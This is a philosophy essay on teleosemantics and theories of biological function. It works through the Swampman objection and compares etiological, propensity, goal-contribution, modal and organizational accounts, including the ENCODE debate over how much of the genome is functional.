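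Some of what Swampman lacks is not in dispute. He seems to remember Davidson's past, but he cannot really remember it because he did not live through it. If he thinks he is going home to his wife, he is wrong, because he has never married. Many philosophers also hold, following Hilary Putnam, that what people mean by "water" depends partly on which liquid they have dealt with. On that view, Swampman's lack of history would affect some of his thoughts even if teleosemantics were false.

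Teleosemantics allows that Swampman has a great deal in common with Davidson, including the same chemical activity in his brain. Some philosophers define *narrow content* as whatever comes closest to ordinary content while depending only on what is inside a person's skin. By definition, Swampman shares all of Davidson's narrow content. But teleosemantics denies that any of Swampman's states is true or false in the ordinary way.

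Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, identifies the states for which this denial seems odd. We may doubt that a replica of Papineau could think about Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column, since it has never had contact with them. But when the replica climbs out of the water it is standing in onto a dry bank, it seems to represent the water as wet and the bank as a better place to sit.

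How long Swampman would go without thoughts depends on the theory. Under Neander's 1991 definition, his organs would never have functions, though those of his distant descendants might. Millikan's derived functions would not give him thoughts at first, because what he learned would have to derive its functions from his learning mechanisms, which have none. On Shea's account, learning from feedback or staying alive can stabilize an outcome, so some of his states could have content within days. This result is less extreme but still strange, because Swampman would start to have thoughts without any noticeable change in what he did.

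### A reliable habit

One reply is that our intuitions about such creatures come from habit. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without a history of selection, so we have learned to infer function directly from the look of design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Neander, whose *Functions as Selected Effects* defends the etiological theory against several influential objections. The habit never misleads us about real rabbits, but it may do so about a rabbit with no history of selection.

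The reply explains why we would have the intuition even if it were false, but it does not show that the intuition is false. If functions depended only on how a part is built and what it does, we would have the same habit, and we would be right to apply it to the accidental rabbits too.

In 1996, Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel. The replica matches the original molecule for molecule, except that its "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of gas in its "tank". Dretske objects to calling the gauge broken, as we are tempted to do, because that implies it was designed to do something, and nobody designed it. He argues that if we should correct our intuition about the gauge, perhaps we should also correct our intuition that Swampman has thoughts.

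Dretske seems right about the gauge, but the example is less helpful about Swampman. The needle does nothing that would make it a gauge, so only a history could make it a broken one. But Swampman's brain states vary with his surroundings and guide him successfully. A closer comparison would be a replica whose needle moved with the amount of gas in the tank. Many people would say that this needle showed how much gas was left, though they might be relying on their own use of it. The Tercel example therefore better supports the claim that failure requires a history than the claim that success does.

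### Water that is not water

The other main reply is that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant, even if we cannot get rid of them. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, "XYZ". A visitor would call it water and would be wrong, because water is H2O. Millikan says people make the same mistake about the double's heart, which shows enough signs of purpose to fool even sophisticated people. This reply appeals to theoretical definitions, as Millikan did when she answered the objection about Harvey.

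David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in 1997 that this reply is not open to teleosemantics. Papineau describes their example in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to restore beliefs that patients can no longer form. One night, drifting molecules form a perfect replica of an implant. A surgeon uses it by mistake, and it works perfectly. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant has no history, so a belief's history does not seem to be what we care about.

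Papineau adds a more disturbing example from Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student who asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought that they might be conscious even without beliefs, and that this would be reason enough not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. These people object to killing creatures that make plans and form relationships, which Swamppeople could not do if they had no states with content.

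Papineau separates the role of a belief from whatever fills it. The role is roughly what everyone knows about beliefs, such as that they respond to the surroundings and guide action. According to teleosemantics, the states that fill this role in the actual world are states with a history of selection. In an imaginary world, something else might fill it, and Papineau thinks our moral and practical concerns depend on the role rather than on what fills it. Similarly, someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would gladly drink from a pool of XYZ, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on the chemistry of water.

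This answers the argument about what we care about, but it creates another problem. Papineau was willing to leave open whether "belief" refers to whatever fills the role in each imagined world. If it does, Swampman has beliefs. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in 2002 that teleosemantics then differs little from *analytic functionalism*, the view that "belief" means whatever state plays a certain causal role. That criticism seems fair, because allowing beliefs without any history means giving up the most distinctive claim of teleosemantics about what beliefs are.

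The philosopher Peter Schulte raised another objection to the comparison with water in 2020. Being H2O is what makes something water, because it explains the properties by which we recognize water. Covering 71% of the Earth doesn't explain those properties, so it isn't what makes the liquid water. We recognize beliefs by what they do now, and Schulte argues that only something about their present makeup could explain that. Swampman's states do the same things as Davidson's, so the explanation should be something they have in common.

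In 2022, Papineau replied that Schulte was asking for the wrong explanation. What makes something a member of a kind need not explain why each member has its typical features. It has to explain why those features *go together*. Systems that represent things tend to share several:

- One part produces states that another part uses.
- Different states stand for different circumstances in the same range, such as prey in different directions.
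- Many different stimuli can lead to the same state.
- Some states serve only as steps toward others, as representations of edges help the brain work out shapes.
- Learning adjusts both what produces a state and what the state leads to.

Animals have evolved such systems independently many times, so common ancestry does not explain the similarities. Papineau explains them by arguing that selection repeatedly favored animals that fitted their behavior to their circumstances. He compares representation with being an aerial insectivore. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop well because selection shaped them for catching insects in flight. On his account, this kind of history makes something an aerial insectivore, and a similar history makes something a representation. He now concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

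But on Papineau's account, a swallow that came together by accident and lived by catching flies in the air would not be an aerial insectivore, even though the term seems to describe how an animal feeds and not how it came to feed that way. What explains why a kind's features go together may not be what makes something a member of that kind. Papineau also grants that history might not add much to our understanding of how representation works today. His argument answers Schulte by showing that a kind *could* have a historical nature even if we recognize its members by what they do, but it does not show that representation must be such a kind.

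### What if Swampman were real?

Papineau's replies depend on Swampman's being imaginary. In 2001, he thought that teleosemantics could dismiss a few real cases, much as chemists can tolerate rare molecules of heavy water, but that plenty of real Swamppeople would refute it. By 2016, he held that even one would make the theory false, because not all representing creatures would then share a history of selection. Millikan disagrees. She thinks that if a planet really had produced an accidental double, the usual signs of purpose would be less reliable than we thought, but what purpose is would not change.

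Millikan's position fits the comparison with water better. If explorers found one lake of XYZ, chemists would not conclude that water had never been H2O. Papineau's earlier view that the number of cases matters was also right, because if half the world's lakes contained XYZ, "water" might turn out to cover two substances, as "jade" did.

Other philosophers think Swampman can matter without being real. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, treats the case as an illustration of scientific reasoning, which can be useful even if it isn't an example of anything that exists. Suppose neuroscientists recorded from Swampman's visual cortex without knowing where he came from. They would presumably draw the same conclusions about what his cells represent as they would about Davidson's, and it is unclear what they should retract on learning that lightning created him. Teleosemanticists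 can say that the researchers were relying on a history that real brains always have, just as Harvey relied on one without knowing it.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, also rejects the reply that Swampman is fictitious, and offers a similar argument that uses only real organisms. The first animal with a useful new part is a real case a little like Swampman, though the rest of its body has a normal history.

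### Kinds and causal powers

Fodor supported a more general argument that science should ignore history when it classifies things. Sciences look for causal explanations, and what a thing can cause now depends on its present properties. On this argument, sciences should therefore group things by their present causal powers. When Swampman first appears, his kidneys and brain states have the same causal powers as Davidson's, so they belong to the same scientific kinds. Psychology then has no use for a notion of belief that separates Swampman's brain states from Davidson's.

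The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this would require radical changes in biology. Grouping kidneys by what they can do would include Swampman's but exclude those of many people on dialysis, whose kidneys can no longer filter their blood adequately. Biologists also define some kinds by history. An animal's offspring must descend from it, and parts can be homologous even if they can now do very different things.

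Species are a more disputed example. Papineau holds that to be a tiger is to descend from the first tigers, so an accidental replica would not be one. He compares tigers to copies of *Moby Dick*, which share their words because they all go back to one original. The philosopher Michael Devitt argues instead that an animal is a tiger partly because of internal features, namely its genes and the way they guide its development. Papineau answers that this explains how each tiger comes to have its features but not why the same combination of genes recurs in all of them, which he attributes to common descent.

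Even if we set species aside, biology has enough historical kinds to refute the claim that such kinds have no place in science. But biologists also classify by present powers, as when they call an animal a predator, so the existence of historical kinds does not settle whether belief is one. That depends on whether psychology needs states that can be correct or incorrect, and whether such states require a history.

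### Would it feel anything?

The hardest form of the objection concerns consciousness. Many philosophers find it plausible that what someone feels at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If they are right, and Davidson was looking at a red flower when the lightning struck, Swampman begins his existence with a sensation of red. Presumably it then *seems* to him that he is seeing something red. But seeming to see something red apparently means being in a state with content, and according to teleosemantics he has no such states.

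Dretske avoided the problem by denying that experience depends only on the present physical state. In his view, what an experience is like depends on what it represents, so a creature whose states have no content feels nothing. This is consistent, but very hard to believe. If Swampman broke his leg, he would scream and clutch it, and his brain activity would be the same as anyone else's with a broken leg. Dretske has to say that Swampman is not in pain, only because he lacks the right history.

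Teleosemanticists who find this unacceptable could say that Swampman has a sensation of red even though nothing seems red to him. Papineau's view of consciousness allows this. He holds that conscious states represent things, but not because of how they feel, so a state that felt the same could have represented something else or nothing. But it is hard to say what a sensation of red would be like for someone to whom nothing seemed red. Pain may be easier to separate from content, since a pain could arguably hurt without representing anything.

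They could also accept that it seems to Swampman that he sees something red, but deny that this seeming is true or false in the ordinary way. This fits an old idea that people cannot be mistaken about how things seem to them, but conflicts with the view that they can, for example when they misjudge whether a faint patch looks pink or orange.

For anyone convinced that Swampman would have experiences, this last option seems to have the fewest drawbacks. He can have an inner life, and the theory applies only to states that can be wrong. But this option also means that something can seem to be so to a creature with no history, and teleosemantics would need another theory to explain how.

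## Could functions be defined without looking back?

Philosophers can avoid the conclusion that Swampman has no functions by defining functions without reference to history. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On an etiological theory, no heart or eye in that world has a function. They think this is wrong, and that functions depend on what parts tend to do from now on.

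Etiological theorists can dismiss this intuition as they dismissed the one about Swampman. That would be harder if a definition without history could do everything theirs does, which is to separate functions from lucky effects, help explain why a part is there, and allow for a part that cannot perform its function.

### Helping a system do something

Cummins held that functions explain what a system can do, not why its parts are there. He compared organisms to an assembly line, where a worker's function is whatever that worker does that helps explain how the line makes its product. On his definition, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do, if:

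- the part is able to do F in that system;
- the explanation is adequate and relies partly on the part's ability to do F.

For Cummins, the heart has the function of pumping relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. This doesn't depend on whether pumping helps the animal survive. Suppose pigeons lived where food was plentiful and predators were rare, so that flying only wasted energy. Cummins thought we would still say that their wings have the function of enabling them to fly, because we would still need to explain how they fly.

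The definition makes it hard to exclude accidental effects. Cummins considered the noise of the whole circulatory system. Each part adds a sound, and the heart gives the noise its beat, so under the definition the heart seems to have the function of throbbing. He replied that this kind of explanation is worth giving only if the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and if the parts are organized in a complex way. Explaining how a machine solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros meets this standard, but explaining a noise by smaller noises does not. Cummins admitted that the difference was one of degree.

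His reply deals with the noise but not with Millikan's rain clouds. The water cycle has several parts that do different things, and clouds help explain how it returns water to the land. A tumor is an even harder case for his view. It releases signals that make blood vessels grow toward it, and the vessels feed it. This explains a complex ability well, but few people would say that the signals are *for* killing the patient, or for anything else in the patient's body.

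The definition doesn't allow for malfunction either, because a damaged pineal gland fails its first condition. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini describe a repair by the philosopher Brandon Conley, on which a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. This correctly counts one damaged gland among many healthy ones as malfunctioning, but it seems to imply that we could end the malfunction by damaging everyone else's gland too.

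### A tendency to help survival

Bigelow and Pargetter borrowed their definition from a debate about fitness. Critics of Darwin had complained that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase if "the fittest" just means whichever organisms survive. The usual reply is that fitness is a tendency, or *propensity*, to survive and reproduce. An animal can be fit and still die in a landslide, just as a vase can be fragile without ever breaking.

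According to the *propensity theory*, a part has a biological function if it gives the organism a greater tendency to survive in its natural habitat. Most bees never use their stings, but the sting has a function because it would help in the right circumstances. A new part can have a function as soon as it appears. The first striped zebra's stripes had a function because they tended to keep flies away, whatever happened to the zebra afterward.

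Bigelow and Pargetter think this restores the explanatory power of functions. It lets us say that stripes survived *because* they had a function, while on an etiological theory they had to survive before they had one. But the advantage is mostly a matter of wording. Etiological theorists agree that the first stripes tended to deter flies and spread for that reason, though they don't yet call this tendency a function.

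The propensity theory has more trouble explaining why today's zebras have stripes, because what stripes will tend to do in the future did not cause zebras to have them. As Capraru notes in *Teleological functional explanations*, Bigelow and Pargetter accept that a part often exists because earlier parts performed the same function. They are right, but this explanation relies on the part's history.

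The theory excludes pure luck, because a series of lucky escapes is not a standing tendency, but it still counts some accidental benefits as functions. Now that doctors listen to hearts, the sound of a heartbeat improves a person's chances of survival, so the theory gives it the function of alerting doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that this "sounds wrong". They suggest that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping, which would be there whether or not it helped anyone, and that the definition could perhaps exclude such cases, but they don't work out how.

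Forward-looking definitions of function work well for healthy organs in a sick body. An organ's natural habitat is a body in which the other organs work, so a healthy kidney keeps its function even if the heart is failing and nothing the kidney does can save the patient. But a ruined kidney would not make its owner more likely to survive in any habitat. To say it still has a function, we would have to rely on what other kidneys do.

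### Contributions to goals

Christopher Boorse defined functions as contributions to a system's goals. Capraru traces the idea of a goal in this kind of theory to the study of self-correcting machines. A guided missile reaches its target from many starting points and adjusts if something knocks it off course. A homing pigeon does much the same. In this sense, a system can have a goal without thinking about it. On this account, the eye's function is to aid sight because sight helps the animal reach its goals.

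Dong and Piccinini defend a newer version. They object that being goal-directed in this sense seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's parts to have functions. On their account, a function is a *regular* contribution that a type of trait makes to the goals of organisms, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. They count these as goals because populations must pursue them to continue existing.

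Regularity is meant to exclude accidents. Suppose a headache sends someone out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saved a life, but headaches don't regularly save people from bombs, so on this account that is not their function. Giving off heat is not a function of neurons either, because the heat is only a by-product of their work.

Sperm are a harder case, because very few fertilize an egg. Piccinini and Justin Garson answered in 2014 that we should look only at the occasions when sperm do contribute to reproduction. On those occasions, sperm almost always do so by fertilizing an egg.

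On this account, a part malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at the right rate in the right situation. A heart that beats 45 times a minute may be healthy in a sleeping athlete but not in someone running for a bus. Digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood, and Dong and Piccinini count this as a sensible trade-off, not a malfunction. According to *Teleological Functions* (2021), no other account has even begun to explain what the proper rate is. That seems too strong. An etiological theorist can say that part of a heart's function is to speed up during exercise, because earlier hearts helped their owners by doing so.

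Dong and Piccinini explain why parts are there by selection rather than by function. In their view, selection can favor a part because the part already has a function.

Capraru also uses the idea of a goal, but within a historical definition. On his account, earlier hearts, by pumping, helped the animals that grew them reach states those animals were disposed to reach despite disturbances. The present heart is for pumping because that help is part of why it exists. A rock on a beach doesn't adjust itself to reach anything, so its hardness has no function. This is a promising way to exclude rocks, but it still relies on history.

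### Is selection needed after all?

In late 2024, Hundertmark and colleagues replied to Dong and Piccinini in two posts on a philosophy blog. They described an epidemic of pneumonia that stops most of the lungs in a population from supplying oxygen. Lungs would then no longer regularly contribute to survival, so the goal-contribution account seems to imply that they have lost their function and that none of the diseased lungs is malfunctioning. The selected-effects theory avoids this problem because the epidemic doesn't change what lungs were selected for in the past.

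Dong and Piccinini replied in *Rethinking Functions* that a trait's function is the contribution it makes when it does contribute, under appropriate conditions, which do not include epidemics. If the diseased lungs helped anyone survive, they would do so by supplying oxygen, so that is still their function.

In a comment on the reply, Fabian Hundertmark asked whether any part of the type has to do F for F to be its function. If not, parts will have functions that none of them could ever perform. For example, a womb that released mature eggs would help its owner reproduce, so wombs would have the function of releasing eggs. If some parts must do F, the epidemic is a problem again. The most natural solution is to count what lungs did before the epidemic. That would work, but it means looking back, if only by a few years.

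The two sides also disagreed about how regular a contribution has to be. Dong and Piccinini suggested that an effect is regular enough if natural selection *could* act on it. Hundertmark replied that their account then cannot avoid appealing to selection. He is right that their definition would mention selection, but it would not require any selection to have happened. A useful mutation would still have a function from the start, and whether it does is the main point on which the two sides disagree.

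To show that selection is unnecessary for a function, Dong and Piccinini described a bacterium that acquires a gene for resisting antibiotics from another bacterium. The gene protects the recipient immediately. But as Hundertmark pointed out, the gene may have a history of selection in the bacteria it came from. It is also a copy, so it fits Millikan's definition well.

Their earlier example is better. A new mutation lets a bacterium digest a sugar that its ancestors could not use. They think this ability obviously has a function. Hundertmark and colleagues say that if an ability were entirely new, there would be nothing it was *supposed* to do, and it would be useful only by accident. Describing the bacterium in more detail can't settle this, because both sides agree about everything it does. But Hundertmark and colleagues' stricter usage is easier to defend for a theory of error, because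 nobody would say that the next bacterium was failing at anything if it lacked the mutation.

### What would help if it happened

Nanay tried to define the function of a single part without mentioning any other parts, past or present. On his *modal theory*, roughly, a part has the function of doing F if its doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. When a heart skips a beat, it isn't pumping, but pumping would help the organism, so pumping is its function.

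The full definition uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might have been. The less a world differs from ours, the closer it is. A part has the function of doing F if, in some fairly close world other than our own, the part does F and this raises fitness. That world must also be closer than any other non-actual world where the part does F and this doesn't raise fitness. Swampman's heart meets both conditions. A person's ears do not have the function of killing predators by wiggling, because any world where they could do that is too far away.

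Many lucky effects occur in nearby possible worlds. Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, points out that a nightingale's song pleases people, who might then feed the bird. Nanay's definition makes pleasing people a function of the song and holding up glasses a function of the nose.

Nanay can reply that how close a world must be depends on what we are trying to explain. Artiga asks whose explanations matter. If everyone's do, a heart may have a function for one person and none for another. If only scientists' explanations matter, the theory relies on their sense of which effects are important, which a definition of function should account for. The reply is a particular problem for a theory of mind, because Nanay wants to use his functions to explain mental content, and the interests that guide our explanations are themselves states with content.

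The theory also misses what biologists want to know when they ask why a part is there. Many butterflies have spots on their wings that look like eyes. The spots might frighten predators, draw attacks away from the butterfly's body, or attract mates. Each of these effects would help a butterfly if it occurred, so under the modal theory we could conclude, with almost no investigation, that the spots have all three functions. But biologists run experiments to find out which of these effects the spots have actually had.

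Malfunction was supposed to be a strength of the theory, but Artiga found cases that it gets wrong:

- *A damaged eye.* Someone's retina and optic nerve are both damaged. In the closest world where the retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged, so responding does no good. The retina therefore has no function.
- *Two birds that cannot fly.* A kiwi's wings are vestigial, while a sparrow has a badly malformed wing. If both birds are equally far from being able to fly, the theory has to treat the wings alike, though only the sparrow's is defective. Nanay cannot point out that other sparrows fly, because his definition is about single parts.

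Nanay's version of teleosemantics replaces past selection with this kind of possibility. On his view, a state represents something if carrying information about it *would* contribute to fitness. He applies this only to states that directly guide actions, such as the one that represents a cup's position, size and weight as someone reaches for it. He leaves out beliefs and desires, so he doesn't have to explain thoughts about things like smartphones.

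But a lot of information would help someone reaching for a cup, including whether the coffee is poisoned. To keep poison out of the state's content, Nanay has to say that any possible world where the state carries that information is too distant to count. The cutoff again depends on what someone wants to explain.

### Maintaining what maintains you

The *organizational theory*, which Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2009, comes closest to explaining why a part is there without appealing to ancestors. On this theory, a part has the function of doing F if:

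- by doing F, it helps maintain the organization of a system;
- that organization produces and maintains the part;
- different parts of the system do different things to maintain it.

A heart pumps blood to the rest of the body, which supplies the heart with oxygen and nutrients. The heart is still there this evening partly because it pumped this morning. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting and vaporizing wax, but it has no separate parts with different roles.

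The thudding of the heart doesn't maintain anything, so it is not a function. Some harmful conditions are harder to exclude. *A domino theory of disease* raises the worry that certain disease states keep themselves going much as healthy parts do, as obesity did in Boorse's example. Defenders can answer that a disease does not maintain the *organism*. This is right for most diseases, but a condition might both help keep a patient alive and do damage.

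According to the theory's defenders, a heart malfunctions when it stops contributing properly to the organism's maintenance. This makes sense for a weak heart, which still contributes something. A pineal gland that has never secreted melatonin contributes nothing, so it doesn't meet the definition. The theory has to base the gland's function on what other pineal glands do, as Conley's repair did.

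Capraru's counterexample is the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which infects mice and makes them less afraid of cats. The parasite can reproduce sexually only inside a cat, so it benefits if a cat eats the mouse. This change in behavior seems to have the function of spreading the parasite. But it doesn't help maintain the mouse or the larger system made up of the mouse and its parasites, because the cat destroys both. The organizational theory therefore implies that the change has no function.

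Semen raises a similar problem within a single species, since it does nothing to keep a male alive. The theory's defenders responded in 2011 by allowing the system to extend across generations. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this gives up the difference between the two theories. They use the example of a donkey:

1. Donkey semen has helped maintain a lineage of donkeys by helping donkeys reproduce.
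2. That lineage produces and maintains donkey semen.
3. So this donkey's semen exists now partly because earlier semen helped its ancestors reproduce.

The third line is an etiological explanation. Mossio and Saborido replied that Artiga and Martínez had misunderstood the theory. The system Mossio and Saborido have in mind is a network of parts that depend on one another, not the lineage, and we are supposed to describe it without reference to time or to what produced what.

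That answer keeps the theory separate from etiological ones, but it makes the theory less attractive. Its appeal was that it explained why a part is there, which is hard to do without saying what produced or preserved the part. If we put the time back in, even the heart's case is historical, since the heart is there this evening because of what it did this morning. This history is much shorter than the one Neander requires, and it belongs to one animal. Nicholas Shea accepts this kind of history when he counts an organism's survival among the processes that stabilize an outcome.

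### What biologists mean

Neander claimed that her definition captured how biologists use the word "function". In 1994, the philosopher Ron Amundson and the fish biologist George Lauder argued that anatomists mostly use the word in Cummins's sense instead. An anatomist who wants to know how a fish opens its mouth works out which muscles pull on which bones and how the bones act as levers. The answer doesn't depend on what selection favored, which is often difficult or impossible to find out.

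Their point is a good one, but other biologists may still mean something historical by "function". According to Artiga, many philosophers think that the etiological definition suits the study of evolution and animal behavior, while Cummins's definition suits physiology and the study of development. Davini, in *Function Pluralism in Biology*, distinguishes this view, which gives each discipline its own sense of "function", from the view that a single discipline can use several senses.

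Using "function" in several senses can cause trouble when writers don't say which one they mean. ENCODE, a large international project to map activity in the human genome, announced in 2012 that about 80% of the genome was functional. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if that stretch took part in at least one kind of biochemical event in at least one type of cell. For example, a protein might attach to it, or the cell might copy it into RNA.

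Many geneticists had long believed that most human DNA is "junk", meaning that it could change or disappear without harming anyone. Garson reports in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* that these critics accused ENCODE of confusing the selected-effects and causal-role senses of "function", and began to cite philosophers of biology. One way to measure function in the selected-effects sense is to find DNA that selection has kept from changing. Using this method, a group at Oxford estimated in 2014 that about 8% of the human genome is functional. In 2017, the biologist Dan Graur argued that the figure could not exceed 25%.

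Graur's argument relies on harmful mutations. If 80% of the genome were functional, about 56 of the 70 or so new mutations in each baby would fall in functional DNA. If one in ten of those were harmful, each baby would have 5.6 new harmful mutations. In a standard model in which harmful mutations act independently, average fitness would settle at e^−5.6, or about 0.4%, of the fitness of someone with no harmful mutations. Each couple would need roughly 540 children for two to survive and have children of their own. If only 10% of the genome is functional, the same calculation gives 0.7 new harmful mutations per baby and about 4 children per couple.

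The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and the numbers are lower if selection mainly removes people who carry many harmful mutations at once. But the argument applies to any sense of "function" on which losing the function reduces someone's chances of surviving or having children, so it counts against the 80% figure on the propensity and goal-contribution theories as well as the etiological one.

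Even Cummins's definition doesn't clearly support ENCODE's figure, which is better described as a measure of activity. Under that definition, a part has a function only if it helps explain something the whole system can do. A cell may copy a stretch of DNA into RNA that it promptly destroys, and this copying doesn't help explain anything the cell can do.

The dispute over the word "function" has since eased. In 2014, members of the project acknowledged that biochemical activity is not always evidence of function, and wrote that their maps of this activity mattered far more than any estimate of how much of the genome is functional. Geneticists still don't agree on how much is, partly because selection can be too weak to detect and because some DNA may matter for its length rather than its exact sequence.

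### More than one kind of function

By the end of the 2024 exchange, Dong and Piccinini had accepted that there are several useful notions of function, at least one of which involves selection, but they still regard contributions to goals as the core notion. Hundertmark replied that a pluralist has to say where each notion is useful. Showing that a part makes some contribution isn't enough, because the selected-effects theory also assumes that parts do useful things before selection favors them.

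His demand is fair and sometimes easy to meet. An anatomist explaining a fish's jaw needs Cummins's notion. A conservationist asking whether a species can cope with a warmer climate needs to know what its traits will tend to do there, whatever they did in the past. Teleosemantics needs functions that a part can have without being able to perform them, and that do not depend on anyone's interests. Cummins's and Nanay's functions depend on what we want to explain. The propensity, goal-contribution and organizational theories avoid this dependence, but they have to rely on what other parts of the same type do, or did before something went wrong, to explain how a part can be completely broken.

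Artiga's own position is less strict than most etiological theories. He later proposed that selected effects are the *paradigm case* of function rather than a definition that every function must meet. In the clearest cases, such as hearts, parts varied among an animal's ancestors, offspring inherited them, and they contributed to the fitness of a larger whole. Other cases have only some of these features. In a small herd where every zebra has stripes, there is no variation for selection to act on. A synapse that outlasts competing synapses has no offspring to inherit its traits. The gene that disables a fruit fly's sperm spreads without benefiting the fly.

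On this view, functions and selected effects only partly overlap, and it is a mistake to look for a definition that draws a sharp line through such cases. That would explain why each attempt to include synapses but exclude rocks has led to new counterexamples.

It would also make the connection that a rat learns in a laboratory box, and most of what people learn, marginal cases of function. Whether that matters for content depends on what "marginal" means. A learned connection could be marginal in the way that a penguin is an unusual bird, in which case it would still fully have a function. But if it is marginal in the way that a nearly bald man is a borderline case of baldness, there may be no definite answer to whether it has a function, or to whether a state that depends on it can be wrong.
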